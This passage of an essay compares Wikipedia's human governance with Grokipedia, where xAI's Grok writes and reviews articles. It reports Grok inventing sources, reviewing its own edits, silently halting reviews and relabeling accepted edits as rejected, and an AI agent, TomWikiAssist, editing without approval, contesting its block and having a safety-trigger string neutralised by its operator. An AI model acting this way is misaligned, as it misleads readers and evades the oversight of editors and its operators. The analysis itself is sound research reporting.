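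Editors filed complaints on a site shared by all the Wikimedia projects, and the regional news site Balkan Insight wrote about the Jasenovac article in 2018. By 2020, largely through volunteers' efforts, many of the administrators had lost their powers and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The Wikimedia Foundation published its own assessment in 2021, after most of the work was done. New administrators have since written rules for their own conduct, but one of them told the researchers that repairing and protecting the site still takes time they need for other things.

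### Why the Serbian edition resisted better

The Serbian edition should have been about as tempting a target. Kharazian and colleagues attribute its resistance mainly to how its editors had organized it:

| | Croatian edition | Serbian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Active editors, monthly average since 2016 | 181 | 318 |
| Early route to becoming an administrator | Personal ties to those in charge | A month of editing |
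| Removing an administrator | No written procedure as of June 2021 | A vote, under written rules |
| Safeguards in elections | Extra accounts commonly used to rig them | Voters need three months' standing and recent edits |
| Links with outsiders | Few partnerships or outreach projects | An active local nonprofit, Wikimedia Serbia |

The second row is surprising. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled giving administrator powers to anyone who stayed for a month, and the power to appoint administrators to anyone who stayed for two. This quickly produced a large and mixed group of people with powers, in which no single faction could outvote or expel the others, even though such a policy seems to invite infiltrators. One editor put the division between liberals and right-wingers at about 50–50. The edition adopted its formal rules before anybody had enough control to block them.

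The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two editions and on people's memories. The researchers spoke to only four editors whose main project was the Serbian edition, including the founder, and people who avoided a disaster may give their decisions too much credit. The Serbian edition also had more potential contributors, with about 7.3 million speakers compared with 4.9 million for the other edition. Avoiding a takeover didn't make its articles neutral. An early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosniaks, played down the killings.

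Croatian Wikipedia may not be unique. Kharazian and colleagues mention similar complaints about the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions. In the Azerbaijani case, editors described private decision-making, abuse of blocks and distorted articles on the Armenian genocide. The complaint led to one administrator's removal in 2019, but a steward acknowledged that this hadn't fixed the edition's problems.

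### The Holocaust in Poland on English Wikipedia

A small group of editors may be able to control a subject on Wikipedia without controlling the whole edition, if few other people edit that subject. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein accused a small group on the English Wikipedia of spending a decade promoting a version of history favored by Polish nationalists. They said the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and implied that most Jews supported Communism.

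The two historians examined two dozen articles and more than 300 talk pages, noticeboards and arbitration cases, according to Klein's later account for Chapman University, *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia* (2023). They found dozens of examples. Nathan TeBlunthuis reviewed the essay in a research column (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023). He called it an important contribution and accepted its main finding that the articles were systematically misleading.

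The editors the essay criticized included Piotr Konieczny, another author of that column and the sociologist who had earlier studied the Arbitration Committee's decisions. Within a week after the essay appeared, he wrote a rebuttal in Wyborcza, the Polish newspaper that had carried the historians' summary (The Signpost, 2023). He denied that anybody had set out to distort history and said the essay misrepresented editors and their discussions. He and others also argued that it relied too much on the account of Icewhiz, an opponent of theirs whom Wikipedia had banned for harassment.

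These replies address motive more than the accuracy of the articles. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether anyone conspired to add it, or on how the person who first complained behaved. Proving that the errors were "intentional", as the essay's title puts it, is much harder than proving that they exist, because ordinary editors with similar views may produce the same pattern without any plan. We also can't estimate how common such errors are across the subject from two dozen articles chosen because they looked troublesome.

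Errors on this subject can last a long time. In 2019 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that English Wikipedia had for 15 years included a claim that the Germans gassed 200,000 Poles in a death camp in Warsaw. There was a concentration camp in Warsaw, but the gas chambers and the 200,000 deaths were a myth.

The Arbitration Committee opened a case four days after the essay appeared, though nobody had requested one. It had already heard several cases on the subject, including one in 2009 about editors who coordinated through a secret mailing list. In May 2023, it banned three editors from the topic. The historians had accused two of them, and the third had been on the other side of the dispute.

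The committee also tightened the rules on sources. If someone removes a source other than a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or a publication by a reputable institution, nobody may restore it until editors agree to on the talk page. This makes weak sources easier to remove than to restore, and an administrator can enforce the rule without deciding what happened in Poland in 1943.

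The committee did not rule on whether the articles were accurate. Klein complained that it had policed editors' conduct and left the distortions in place. That is a fair account of the limits on its power, and they are a serious weakness here, because an editor who misleads readers politely is harder to sanction than one who loses his temper while correcting him. But a committee with power over the text would have helped the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia impose their own views on its articles.

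### When the winners use the neutrality policy

Both sides in these disputes appeal to neutrality. A study of rival camps on Wikipedia, covering 5,414 editor profiles, found that the winning camps used neutrality policies as weapons. This is possible because editors themselves decide how much weight each view deserves, and a camp that wins that argument can remove its opponents' additions as policy violations.

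That makes it harder to interpret what Shi and colleagues found about policy citations. If Anna and Ben each cite the neutrality policy ten times and then agree on a sentence, the count is 20. It is also 20 if Anna cites the policy 20 times to remove everything Ben writes.

One camp's victory isn't always bad for readers. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), by the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, traces how the English Wikipedia became much firmer about pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In Wikipedia's early years, the neutrality policy was ambiguous, and people could read it as requiring a sympathetic hearing for such ideas. Editors who wanted to label them as false won a series of disputes over what the policy meant. Many of their opponents became discouraged and left, which made later disputes easier to win.

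The losing editors left, as others did on Croatian Wikipedia, but the articles moved toward what most scientists think, whereas the article on Jasenovac moved away from what most historians think. We couldn't tell the two cases apart if we looked only at whether one side had driven out the other. It also matters that the opponents of pseudoscience had to persuade other editors in public, with sources anyone could check, and never controlled who could be an administrator.

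### What keeps one camp from taking over

Balance among editors is the most appealing protection because nobody has to enforce it, but it is easy to lose. A few blocks or a few months of abuse can drive off one side, and an obscure subject may never have attracted editors from both sides. One of Kharazian's interviewees, who worked on removing climate change denial from many language editions, warned that even the English Wikipedia has too few editors to watch its less visible articles.

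Outside scrutiny can make up for some of this. It took historians from outside Wikipedia to get the 2023 case opened, and the committee could act within days because it didn't depend on the editors the historians had accused. Croatian editors had nobody comparable in their own edition, so they had to appeal to volunteers and staff across Wikipedia, most of whom couldn't read the articles and were reluctant to interfere in another edition's affairs.

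The power to remove administrators is probably the most important protection, because administrators who can't lose their positions can undo the others by blocking the people who would have provided balance and dismissing complaints from outside. A written removal procedure isn't enough if only the winning camp is left to vote, because that camp will keep its own people in office. The Serbian edition wrote its rules while it still had two sides to vote on them, but an edition that has already lost one side needs somebody from outside to step in.

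People who oversee an AI model would need these protections at least as much. Kharazian and colleagues found that a takeover starts with a valuable target, and a model's rules would be more valuable to a determined group than any single edition of Wikipedia because they affect what the model writes on every subject. If a company invited the public to help write those rules, it could recruit people with opposed views from the start and let outsiders inspect the decisions. It would be harder to let participants remove administrators, because the administrators are company employees and participants have no vote on their employment.

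## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and reviewed by one model

The administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia had to drive out editors who disagreed with them, but Grokipedia has no human editors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides whether to change them, while people can only suggest changes.

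Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles and listed more than 6 million by August 2026. Much of its early text came from Wikipedia, so researchers can compare its articles, which a single model oversees, with Wikipedia articles on the same subjects, where human editors can overrule each other.

### From a highlighted passage to a verdict

Suppose Anna's sentence about the United Nations and its 160 wars appears in Grokipedia, and Ben wants to remove it. He can't delete it himself, so he has to register, highlight the sentence, and fill in a form with the change he wants and links to his evidence. His suggestion joins a queue with the status "in review". Grok evaluates it, marks it "approved" or "rejected", and writes an explanation. An approved suggestion becomes "implemented" once the text has changed. Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes.

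*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) describes Grok as a centralized reviewer. On most Wikipedia pages, an edit goes live immediately and any other editor can then undo it. On Grokipedia, Grok reviews each suggestion before it goes live, and it is the only reviewer. If Grok rejects a suggestion, the user can try again with different wording or better evidence, but can't ask for a third opinion or open a request for comment. Other users have no say in the request either. Someone who wants to keep the existing text can only send Grok a suggestion of their own.

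Sources differ on when this system began. Hart (2025) reported in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* that the articles were locked at launch, but the logs include suggestions dated to the launch week.

### Charlie Savage and the articles that never existed

Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found in January 2026 that Grokipedia had an accurate account of his life followed by largely invented criticism of his work. One passage described two articles that don't exist. In the first, dated July 30, 2020, Savage supposedly quoted selectively from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. In the second, dated August 4, a writer for the conservative magazine National Review supposedly attacked him for it.

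Savage listed the errors in a blog post. A reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, who described herself as an experienced Wikipedia editor, then offered to show the post to Grok. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes what happened.

Belmont highlighted the heading of the "Controversies and Criticisms" section and asked Grok to review the post, confirm that it was accurate, and make any necessary corrections. Grok rejected the request as too vague because it proposed no specific changes to the text. Its explanation added that the only evidence was a self-published post by the article's subject, who was "potentially motivated to counter criticisms", and that no independent source confirmed the errors.

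Savage thought this was reasonable as a general policy, and a Wikipedia editor might well have objected to the same request for similar reasons. But Savage couldn't see what independent source would confirm that two articles didn't exist.

He eventually thought of the plea agreement. A Department of Justice press release showed that Clinesmith's agreement dated from August 19, 2020, so nobody could have quoted from it on July 30. Belmont tried again, this time asking only about the passage on selective quotation and citing the press release as well as the blog post.

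Grok deleted the passage. It wrote that the dates made the supposed article unlikely, and it described Savage's post as "reliable as it originates from the subject of the article". In the first decision, the same fact had counted against the post. The two decisions could be reconciled, because a self-interested source becomes more believable when an official document confirms part of it, but Grok didn't give that reason.

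Savage then made further suggestions himself. He hesitated because Wikipedia treats editing one's own article as a conflict of interest, but nobody else was responsible for removing the false claims. He eventually got most of them corrected or deleted, although he is an investigative reporter who could find the right document, and he had help from someone who had already sent Grokipedia more than 100 suggestions.

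### Why it is hard to prove that something never happened

Anybody with a history book can correct an article that gives the wrong date for the attack on Pearl Harbor. But historians and journalists don't normally publish lists of articles that nobody wrote. A denial usually appears in print only after somebody has made the false claim and comes from the person the claim is about. Savage had the best reason to investigate and deny the story, but in its first decision Grok treated that reason as grounds for doubting him.

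The press release helped because Savage could use it to check the invented story's timing, since a document can't be quoted before it exists. If Grok had dated the imaginary article August 25, the press release would have fitted the story and Savage would have needed other evidence. The ease of removing an invention therefore depended partly on how inconsistent it was, although more plausible inventions do more harm.

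Failing to find something can also be good evidence. A newspaper's archive should contain nearly everything the paper has published, so if a careful search doesn't find the article, the article almost certainly doesn't exist. The difficulty is deciding who has to search.

Wikipedia puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the claim in the article. An editor could have removed the passage about Savage and noted that the source didn't exist, and anyone who restored it would have had to produce the source. Because this was a contentious claim about a living person, the editor could have kept removing it without breaking the three-revert rule. These rules don't guarantee that anybody will check, and a false claim about gas chambers in Warsaw stayed on English Wikipedia for 15 years. But an editor who does check and finds a false claim can remove it immediately.

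Grokipedia instead put the burden of proof on Savage. The passage was already in place, so it stayed until he could disprove it. Language models are known to invent sources, so it is odd to presume that text written by one is correct.

### Grok reviews its own suggestions

Grok also suggests changes to the articles and then reviews its own suggestions. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University studied this in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Suggestions from Grok rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Many seemed to draw on the day's news or trending topics on X, Musk's social network. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

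Grok sometimes rejected its own suggestions when it reviewed them. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok suggested adding the refusal to her entry. It then rejected the suggestion because it would favor "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance". Many Wikipedia editors would probably have made the same decision.

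Another suggestion, on January 31, 2026, was more troubling. Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The US government had released a new batch the day before that mentioned him several times. A reviewer who reread the suggested sentence would miss the error unless they also checked the new files.

The two acceptance rates are close, but we would need to know how good the suggestions were to conclude that Grok judged its own about as strictly as everyone else's. If 90% of Grok's own suggestions were sound, accepting two-thirds of them would be too strict. If only half were sound, at least a quarter of the ones it accepted must have been bad. Somebody independent would have to grade a sample before we could use the rates to assess Grok as a reviewer.

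In a later analysis, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) attribute 57.8% of the suggestions in their sample to Grok's two automated accounts. This is lower than the Tow Center's three-quarters mainly because the Tow Center's figure describes the situation after the December surge, while the 57.8% covers everything from launch to the summer of 2026. That period includes the early weeks, when people made most of the suggestions, and the spring, when Grok's own suggestions stopped in stages.

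The samples differ too. The Tow Center copied suggestions from a live feed for the whole site, while DiResta and Robertson collected logs from individual pages, mostly widely viewed ones. Readers may have been more likely to suggest changes to those pages, which would make Grok's share smaller.

### Five months without decisions

DiResta and Robertson began investigating after noticing that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. According to the Tow Center's data, the median suggestion in the first few months had received a decision in about three minutes.

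They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted an uncontroversial update to the article on SpaceX, which had first sold shares to the public on June 12. Other users had already suggested the same update, some of them the day after the sale, and their suggestions were still pending.

Grokipedia doesn't publish a list of its popular pages, but its search box lists the most-viewed titles containing whatever word someone types. To find out how widespread the problem was, the researchers searched for the 10,000 most common title words and found more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits.

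Grok apparently stopped editing altogether around April 24, 2026. None of the logs contained a decision after about that date. The researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after it, and the body text hadn't changed on any of them. The halt affected articles on major politicians in both American parties and on a second-division football club, so it wasn't a ban on particular topics.

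Spam doesn't seem to have caused the halt. About 97% of the submissions were tagged as updating information, and Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of these factual edits before then. The researchers found no public explanation from xAI. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he identified as an xAI team member had acknowledged his complaint but couldn't tell him when reviews would resume.

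By August, 13,002 suggestions in the sample were stuck. If the researchers' figures all cover the same pages, the halt can't account for most of them. New suggestions averaged 216 a week after April, or about 3,200 by early August, so the other 9,800 or so would have been waiting since before the halt. Half of all suggestions got an answer within minutes, while thousands of others may never have got one. Still, about 94% of the suggestions in the sample had received a decision, a much better record than Wikipedia's requests for comment, about a third of which went stale.

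Many of the recorded decisions had also changed. xAI appears to have rewritten the encyclopedia on March 14. Each suggestion was attached to the exact words somebody had highlighted, and when the rewrite changed those words, the software could no longer find them. For suggestions that Grok had accepted, it then changed the label to "rejected" and added the message "Highlighted section not found".

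For example, the Tow Center saved a copy of the edit log for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, which showed ten approved edits from launch week. Nine of them now appear as rejections, although the changes seem to be in the article. A contributor reading the log would conclude that Grok had turned down good suggestions, and a researcher would calculate too low an acceptance rate.

Outsiders could detect this only because someone else had kept a copy. The live feed that the Tow Center copied is no longer available. It worked on January 12, but an archived visit on March 5 returned an error page.

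Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that the site began updating again in late September, about five months after it stopped, and that its articles are often out of date.

The frozen articles also mattered to people who never visited Grokipedia. An analysis from March 2026, cited by DiResta and Robertson, found about 356,000 citations of it in the answers of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That is far fewer than Wikipedia's roughly 25 million, but someone with a false claim in their Grokipedia biography could still see it repeated elsewhere, and from April to September they had no working way to correct it on the site.

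### How the articles differ from Wikipedia's

Two research teams compared Grokipedia's text with Wikipedia's soon after Grokipedia launched. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the site. They split the articles into short overlapping chunks and used software to score how similar each chunk was in meaning to the matching Wikipedia text. Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organization but did this study independently.

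About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia under its license. These had an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, and some were word-for-word copies. Those without the notice averaged 0.77, although a few were also copies, including an article on an Indian power station that kept Wikipedia's typo.

Most articles on contested subjects were in the second group. Of the 2,056 articles the researchers identified on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93.1% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% across the site. The adapted articles also had a public log of what Grok had changed from the Wikipedia version, but the others had none. So readers were less able to see what Grok had done on the subjects where they were most likely to disagree with it.

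The researchers acknowledge that the similarity scores can miss important differences, since changing a single word can alter how a reader understands an event while barely affecting the score. Anna's sentence with "but" and Ben's with "only" could be scored as almost identical.

Grokipedia's sources were weaker on average. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of publications they have discussed often, rated from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Generally reliable sources made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while generally unreliable sources made up 2.9% of Wikipedia's and 5.4% of Grokipedia's. Most citations on both sites were to unrated sources.

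DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that 85.5% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cited at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's, and 21.7% cited a blacklisted one, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a longer article with more citations is more likely to contain at least one bad source.

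Musk could fairly object that this comparison judges his encyclopedia by his opponents' standards, so Triedman and Mantzarlis also used ratings that combine several outside assessments of news sites. The result was similar but milder. Sites scoring 0.6 or higher on a 0-to-1 scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The lowest-scoring sites received only about 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, though this was three times their share on Wikipedia.

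Among the citations, the researchers found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X. One supported a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user in that conversation had started by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok then cited its own answer in the encyclopedia, so the same model supplied the evidence, the article and the review.

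Neither team measured how often the articles were wrong. Evidence on accuracy comes mainly from journalists and from people checking their own entries. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that the wording Grokipedia added to Wikipedia's text often had no supporting source or was misleading. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and judged seven of them to be pure inventions. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and no errors. A separate Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002.

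In *Grokipedia*, Sanger traced several mistakes in his own entry to bad sources and complained that the model didn't use the judgment a person would when sources conflict. A writer in Prospect found that Grok had made up the subtitle of his first book. These people were in a good position to spot mistakes, but they chose articles about themselves and several of them were writing critical reviews, so their counts don't give an error rate for the site.

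### Does Grokipedia cite more sources or fewer?

Two studies seem to contradict each other on how many citations Grokipedia has. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it had almost twice as many as Wikipedia, while *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) found that it had far fewer references. A version of the latter study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Taha Yasseri also helped develop the controversy score *M*.

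The first team counted citations and the second counted references per 1,000 words, which partly explains the difference. A much longer article can have more references in total but fewer per word. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Grokipedia's articles in the second study were only 22% longer than Wikipedia's. With twice as many references, they would have had more per word.

The studies' different samples account for the rest. Yasseri and Mohammadi started with Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles and found usable matches for 17,790 of them. These matches make up about 2% of the articles Grokipedia launched with, and they cover the subjects on which Wikipedia's editors have had the most practice demanding sources from each other. The first study's total depends mainly on the other 98%, where Wikipedia's articles are often short and have few references.

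An invented article about a village shows how both findings can be true:

| Article | Words | References | References per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village, Wikipedia | 300 | 6 | 20 |
| Village, Grokipedia | 1,400 | 14 | 10 |
| Heavily edited article, Wikipedia | 6,281 | About 220 | 35.0 |
| Heavily edited article, Grokipedia | 7,662 | About 159 | 20.8 |

The village figures are made up. The word counts and reference densities for heavily edited articles are the study's averages. Multiplying them gives a slightly inaccurate number of references because articles vary. Grokipedia has more references than Wikipedia for the village but fewer for the heavily edited subject. In both cases, each Grokipedia reference has to support more text than a Wikipedia reference does.

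The density matters more to someone checking an article, because they have nothing to look up when a paragraph has no source. Grokipedia seems to do worse by either measure on the most contested subjects, but on obscure ones it may lead readers to sources that Wikipedia's editors never found.

Yasseri and Mohammadi also used ratings of news outlets' political leanings to compare the two encyclopedias' sources. They found little difference in articles that closely resembled Wikipedia's. In articles that diverged, Grokipedia's sources were further to the right, particularly on religion and history, though they still leaned left on average.

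The researchers suspect that Grokipedia's creators chose this shift, but they couldn't test this because xAI hasn't published its instructions. The shift could also have been less deliberate. Wikipedia's editors discourage the use of several right-leaning outlets, so a model that simply ignored their list would probably cite those outlets more often. In either case, somebody at xAI had to decide which sources the model could use.

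### What a single reviewer takes away

The Prospect article calls disagreement between editors the "magic" behind Wikipedia's reliability. That slightly overstates its role, but politically mixed groups of editors do tend to produce better articles. On Grokipedia, two users who disagree about the United Nations have no reason to answer each other, because each has to persuade Grok instead.

On a Wikipedia talk page, Ben needs wording that Anna can tolerate, because she can undo anything he adds, whereas on Grokipedia he needs wording that gets through the review. He can keep changing the evidence and the phrasing until the review accepts an edit, as Savage and Belmont did for good reasons. People with worse motives can do the same, and the logs include spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically. If one of these attempts succeeds, nobody else can remove the change directly.

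DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of the suggestions humans submitted to Grokipedia, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. Wikipedia's deletion debates also depend on a small minority, but those people read each other's arguments and sometimes object to them. Grokipedia's most active contributors had no shared discussion where they could do this.

Grokipedia's review process also lacks an independent reviewer. When Grok checks a sentence it wrote, it may repeat the same factual error or rely on the same unreliable website. Human editors make mistakes too, but the next editor is likely to make different ones.

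Contributors also lose some protection against being ignored. Wikipedia's editors have no general right to a reply, but their edits stay in the article if nobody objects. On Grokipedia, a suggestion that gets no response changes nothing, so after the reviews stopped in April, every suggestion in the queue had in effect failed, whatever its merits.

### What readers and contributors gained

For several months, most Grokipedia contributors got a decision with a written reason within minutes, which is rare on Wikipedia. A request for comment there usually takes weeks, and an ordinary revert is quick but may come with no explanation.

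Even the refusal Belmont received was useful because it identified missing evidence and a lack of specific changes, both of which she could address. An impatient human reviewer might have refused and only pointed her to a policy.

Grok's explanations were less useful as a guide to future decisions. Someone who noticed that a Wikipedia closer had treated the same source in opposite ways could challenge the closure, but Savage, who noticed the same contradiction in Grok's decisions, could not challenge them. Nobody outside xAI can check whether Grok's written explanation describes what led to the verdict.

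Grokipedia's other advantage is its range. It produced more than 6 million articles in about a year. Adair is scathing about the writing, but he thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and can add context and balance that Wikipedia lacks. He notes that Wikipedia's short article about him emphasizes trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the example of the Canadian actress Ellen David. Wikipedia listed her films in one very long sentence, while Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table.

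DiResta and Robertson also found many thorough, well-organized articles on the site. An encyclopedia could get this wider coverage without adopting Grokipedia's review system if a model found and drafted the material and people decided what to publish.

### Faults of the company and faults of the design

Grokipedia is a poor advertisement for AI encyclopedias in several ways that another company could avoid. xAI didn't have to let the review queue fail without telling anyone, and it could have preserved its old decisions when it rewrote the articles. Other problems would remain even if the company were conscientious:

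| Problem | Could xAI fix it while Grok remains the only author and reviewer? |
|---|---|
| Reviews stopped without notice | Yes, by announcing pauses and answering the backlog |
| The log relabeled accepted edits | Yes, by preserving each decision and each version of the text |
| Invented sources stayed until somebody disproved them | Mostly, by removing claims whose sources it can't find |
| Readers can't see Grok's instructions | Yes, by publishing them |
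| Grok may repeat its own mistakes when it reviews them | Only partly, by giving the reviewer better tools and evidence |
| Nobody else can change the text after Grok refuses | No |

Musk's influence belongs partly in each category. He has previously changed how Grok answers particular questions, according to a New York Times analysis cited by CJR, but how far he can affect Grokipedia's decisions is unclear. Another owner might never interfere, which would be an improvement.

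But the design would still let a single owner interfere with millions of articles at once by changing the model's instructions. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". By contrast, the group that captured Croatian Wikipedia took years and left a public record that others eventually used against it.

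Publishing the instructions would make interference easier to spot, and keeping a reliable history would help people trace it. Using a different model as the reviewer, or having models argue against each other, might catch more mistakes. But even with these changes, Ben couldn't remove a sentence if the reviewer rejected the removal.

The company could go further and publish any suggestion that Grok hadn't answered within about a week. This would copy Wikipedia's presumption that an edit stands until somebody disputes it. It would have prevented the backlog from blocking every correction for five months, but it would also have published the spam and vandalism in the queue. The presumption works on Wikipedia because thousands of other people can revert a bad edit. On Grokipedia, only Grok could have reverted one, and it had stopped working.

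## How Wikipedia's editors oversee machine-written text

Thousands of people can revert a bad edit on Wikipedia, but someone has to notice it first. That became harder after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone could produce a fluent, neatly formatted article in a minute or two. Wikipedia's language editions have responded differently. The English edition has banned most AI-written article text. Editors of the Korean edition built their own AI tool, which tags the edits people make with it, and later limited how much each person could use it.

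### How the English edition arrived at a ban

English-language editors started drafting a general policy on language models soon after ChatGPT came out, but they were too divided to adopt it, and the draft is now a non-binding essay. In 2023 volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that looks for machine-written text and publishes a guide to recognizing it. Editors had more success with narrow rules. In August 2025 the community agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of debate if a model generated it and no human reviewed it. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (2025) lists this as speedy deletion criterion G15. Typical evidence is a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user, or a reference to a book that doesn't exist.

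The guideline came out of a request for comment in October 2025. As quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it was two sentences long, and its only rule was that models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It didn't cover AI text added to existing articles. A proposal to replace it with a fuller guideline failed, but the discussion showed a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit.

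The replacement that succeeded took effect on March 20, 2026. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed it with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, according to Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*. It prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that their text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. There are two exceptions:

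- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline, as *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* quotes it, cautions that models can go beyond such a request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.
- Editors may use a model to help translate an article from another language edition, if they know the original language well enough to check the result.

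Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40–2, and other reports put it at 44–2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. The vote was lopsided by either count, but the low turnout is more striking, since the decision affects over 7 million articles.

Lebleu hadn't expected the rule to pass so easily, but told 404 Media, for *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, that complaints to administrators were increasingly about language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". But David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the rule wasn't strict enough. The German edition had already adopted a ban that covers discussion pages as well as articles and allows permanent blocks for repeat offenders. It passed by 208 votes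 to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

### TomWikiAssist

Two weeks before the English ban, editors caught a program writing articles by itself. The program, TomWikiAssist, was an AI agent, software that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude and wrote mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of its articles as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

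Volunteers who check new articles recognized the style and flagged the account on March 6, 2026. The account replied that it was an AI agent and added a notice to its user page that included the words "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing". One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the account went quiet. Lebleu then blocked it for running a bot without approval. The block was based on conduct, so nobody had to check the articles first.

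Blocked editors can usually still write on their own talk page. A few days later, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what the account was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent's answer, given in its blog post about the affair, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), was that it had chosen the articles itself, and that the operator had set a general direction but hadn't reviewed the edits before they went live.

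Another editor tried the string of characters again, but it no longer worked. Someone later found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the software in between. The agent then posted a complaint on its talk page about the editors' conduct, citing the policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected to the slur "clanker", the trigger string and the requests for its operator's identity. Because the block kept it off the noticeboards, it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing the complaint for it. It then lost access to the talk page too.

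The blog post calls the block "fair" but objects to the questioning, and it leaves out the conduct complaint. The post is poor evidence that a machine protested on its own. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, an executive at a financial technology company, admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Jacobs also called the ban an "overreaction" and said he had wanted to fill gaps in Wikipedia's coverage.

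The agent's promise to take responsibility meant little because Wikipedia had no way to enforce it. An agent loses nothing when editors block it, and its operator can open another account. Editors usually deal with a faulty bot by contacting its operator, but here they had only a name the agent had supplied, which could have been made up. Wikipedia also strictly forbids revealing editors' identities, so the editors weren't sure what they were allowed to do with the name.

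Existing bot rules also fit poorly because they are good at catching accounts that edit unusually fast or in bulk, while an agent can work at a human pace. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through addresses that made it look like an ordinary home user. The Wikipedian points out that neither account was hard to catch. An agent that reveals nothing about itself and avoids the usual stylistic signs would be much harder to detect.

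### Cheap to write, slow to check

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot for an article on a United Nations peacekeeping mission and gets 1,500 words with 20 references in two minutes. If Ben, an editor, needs five minutes to find each source and see whether it supports the text, checking them all will take him an hour and 40 minutes. Checking was always slow, but writing used to be slow too, which limited how much editors had to check. Good prose was also a rough sign that the writer had made an effort, but it no longer is.

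The speedy deletion rule narrows the gap between the effort of generating a page and the effort of checking it. If Ben finds that one of the books doesn't exist, he can ask an administrator to delete the page and doesn't have to look up the other 19. But this works only when the text contains clear signs that a model wrote it. Without them, he has to either check the whole page or find another way to establish that a model wrote it.

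Software can help identify AI text, though how much is disputed. Bayer and Mitchsavl's *To wiki, perchance to groki* describes a test of detectors on the kinds of writing that Wikipedia's editors use models for. Detectors trained on examples averaged 78% accuracy, while those without training averaged 58%, not much better than chance.

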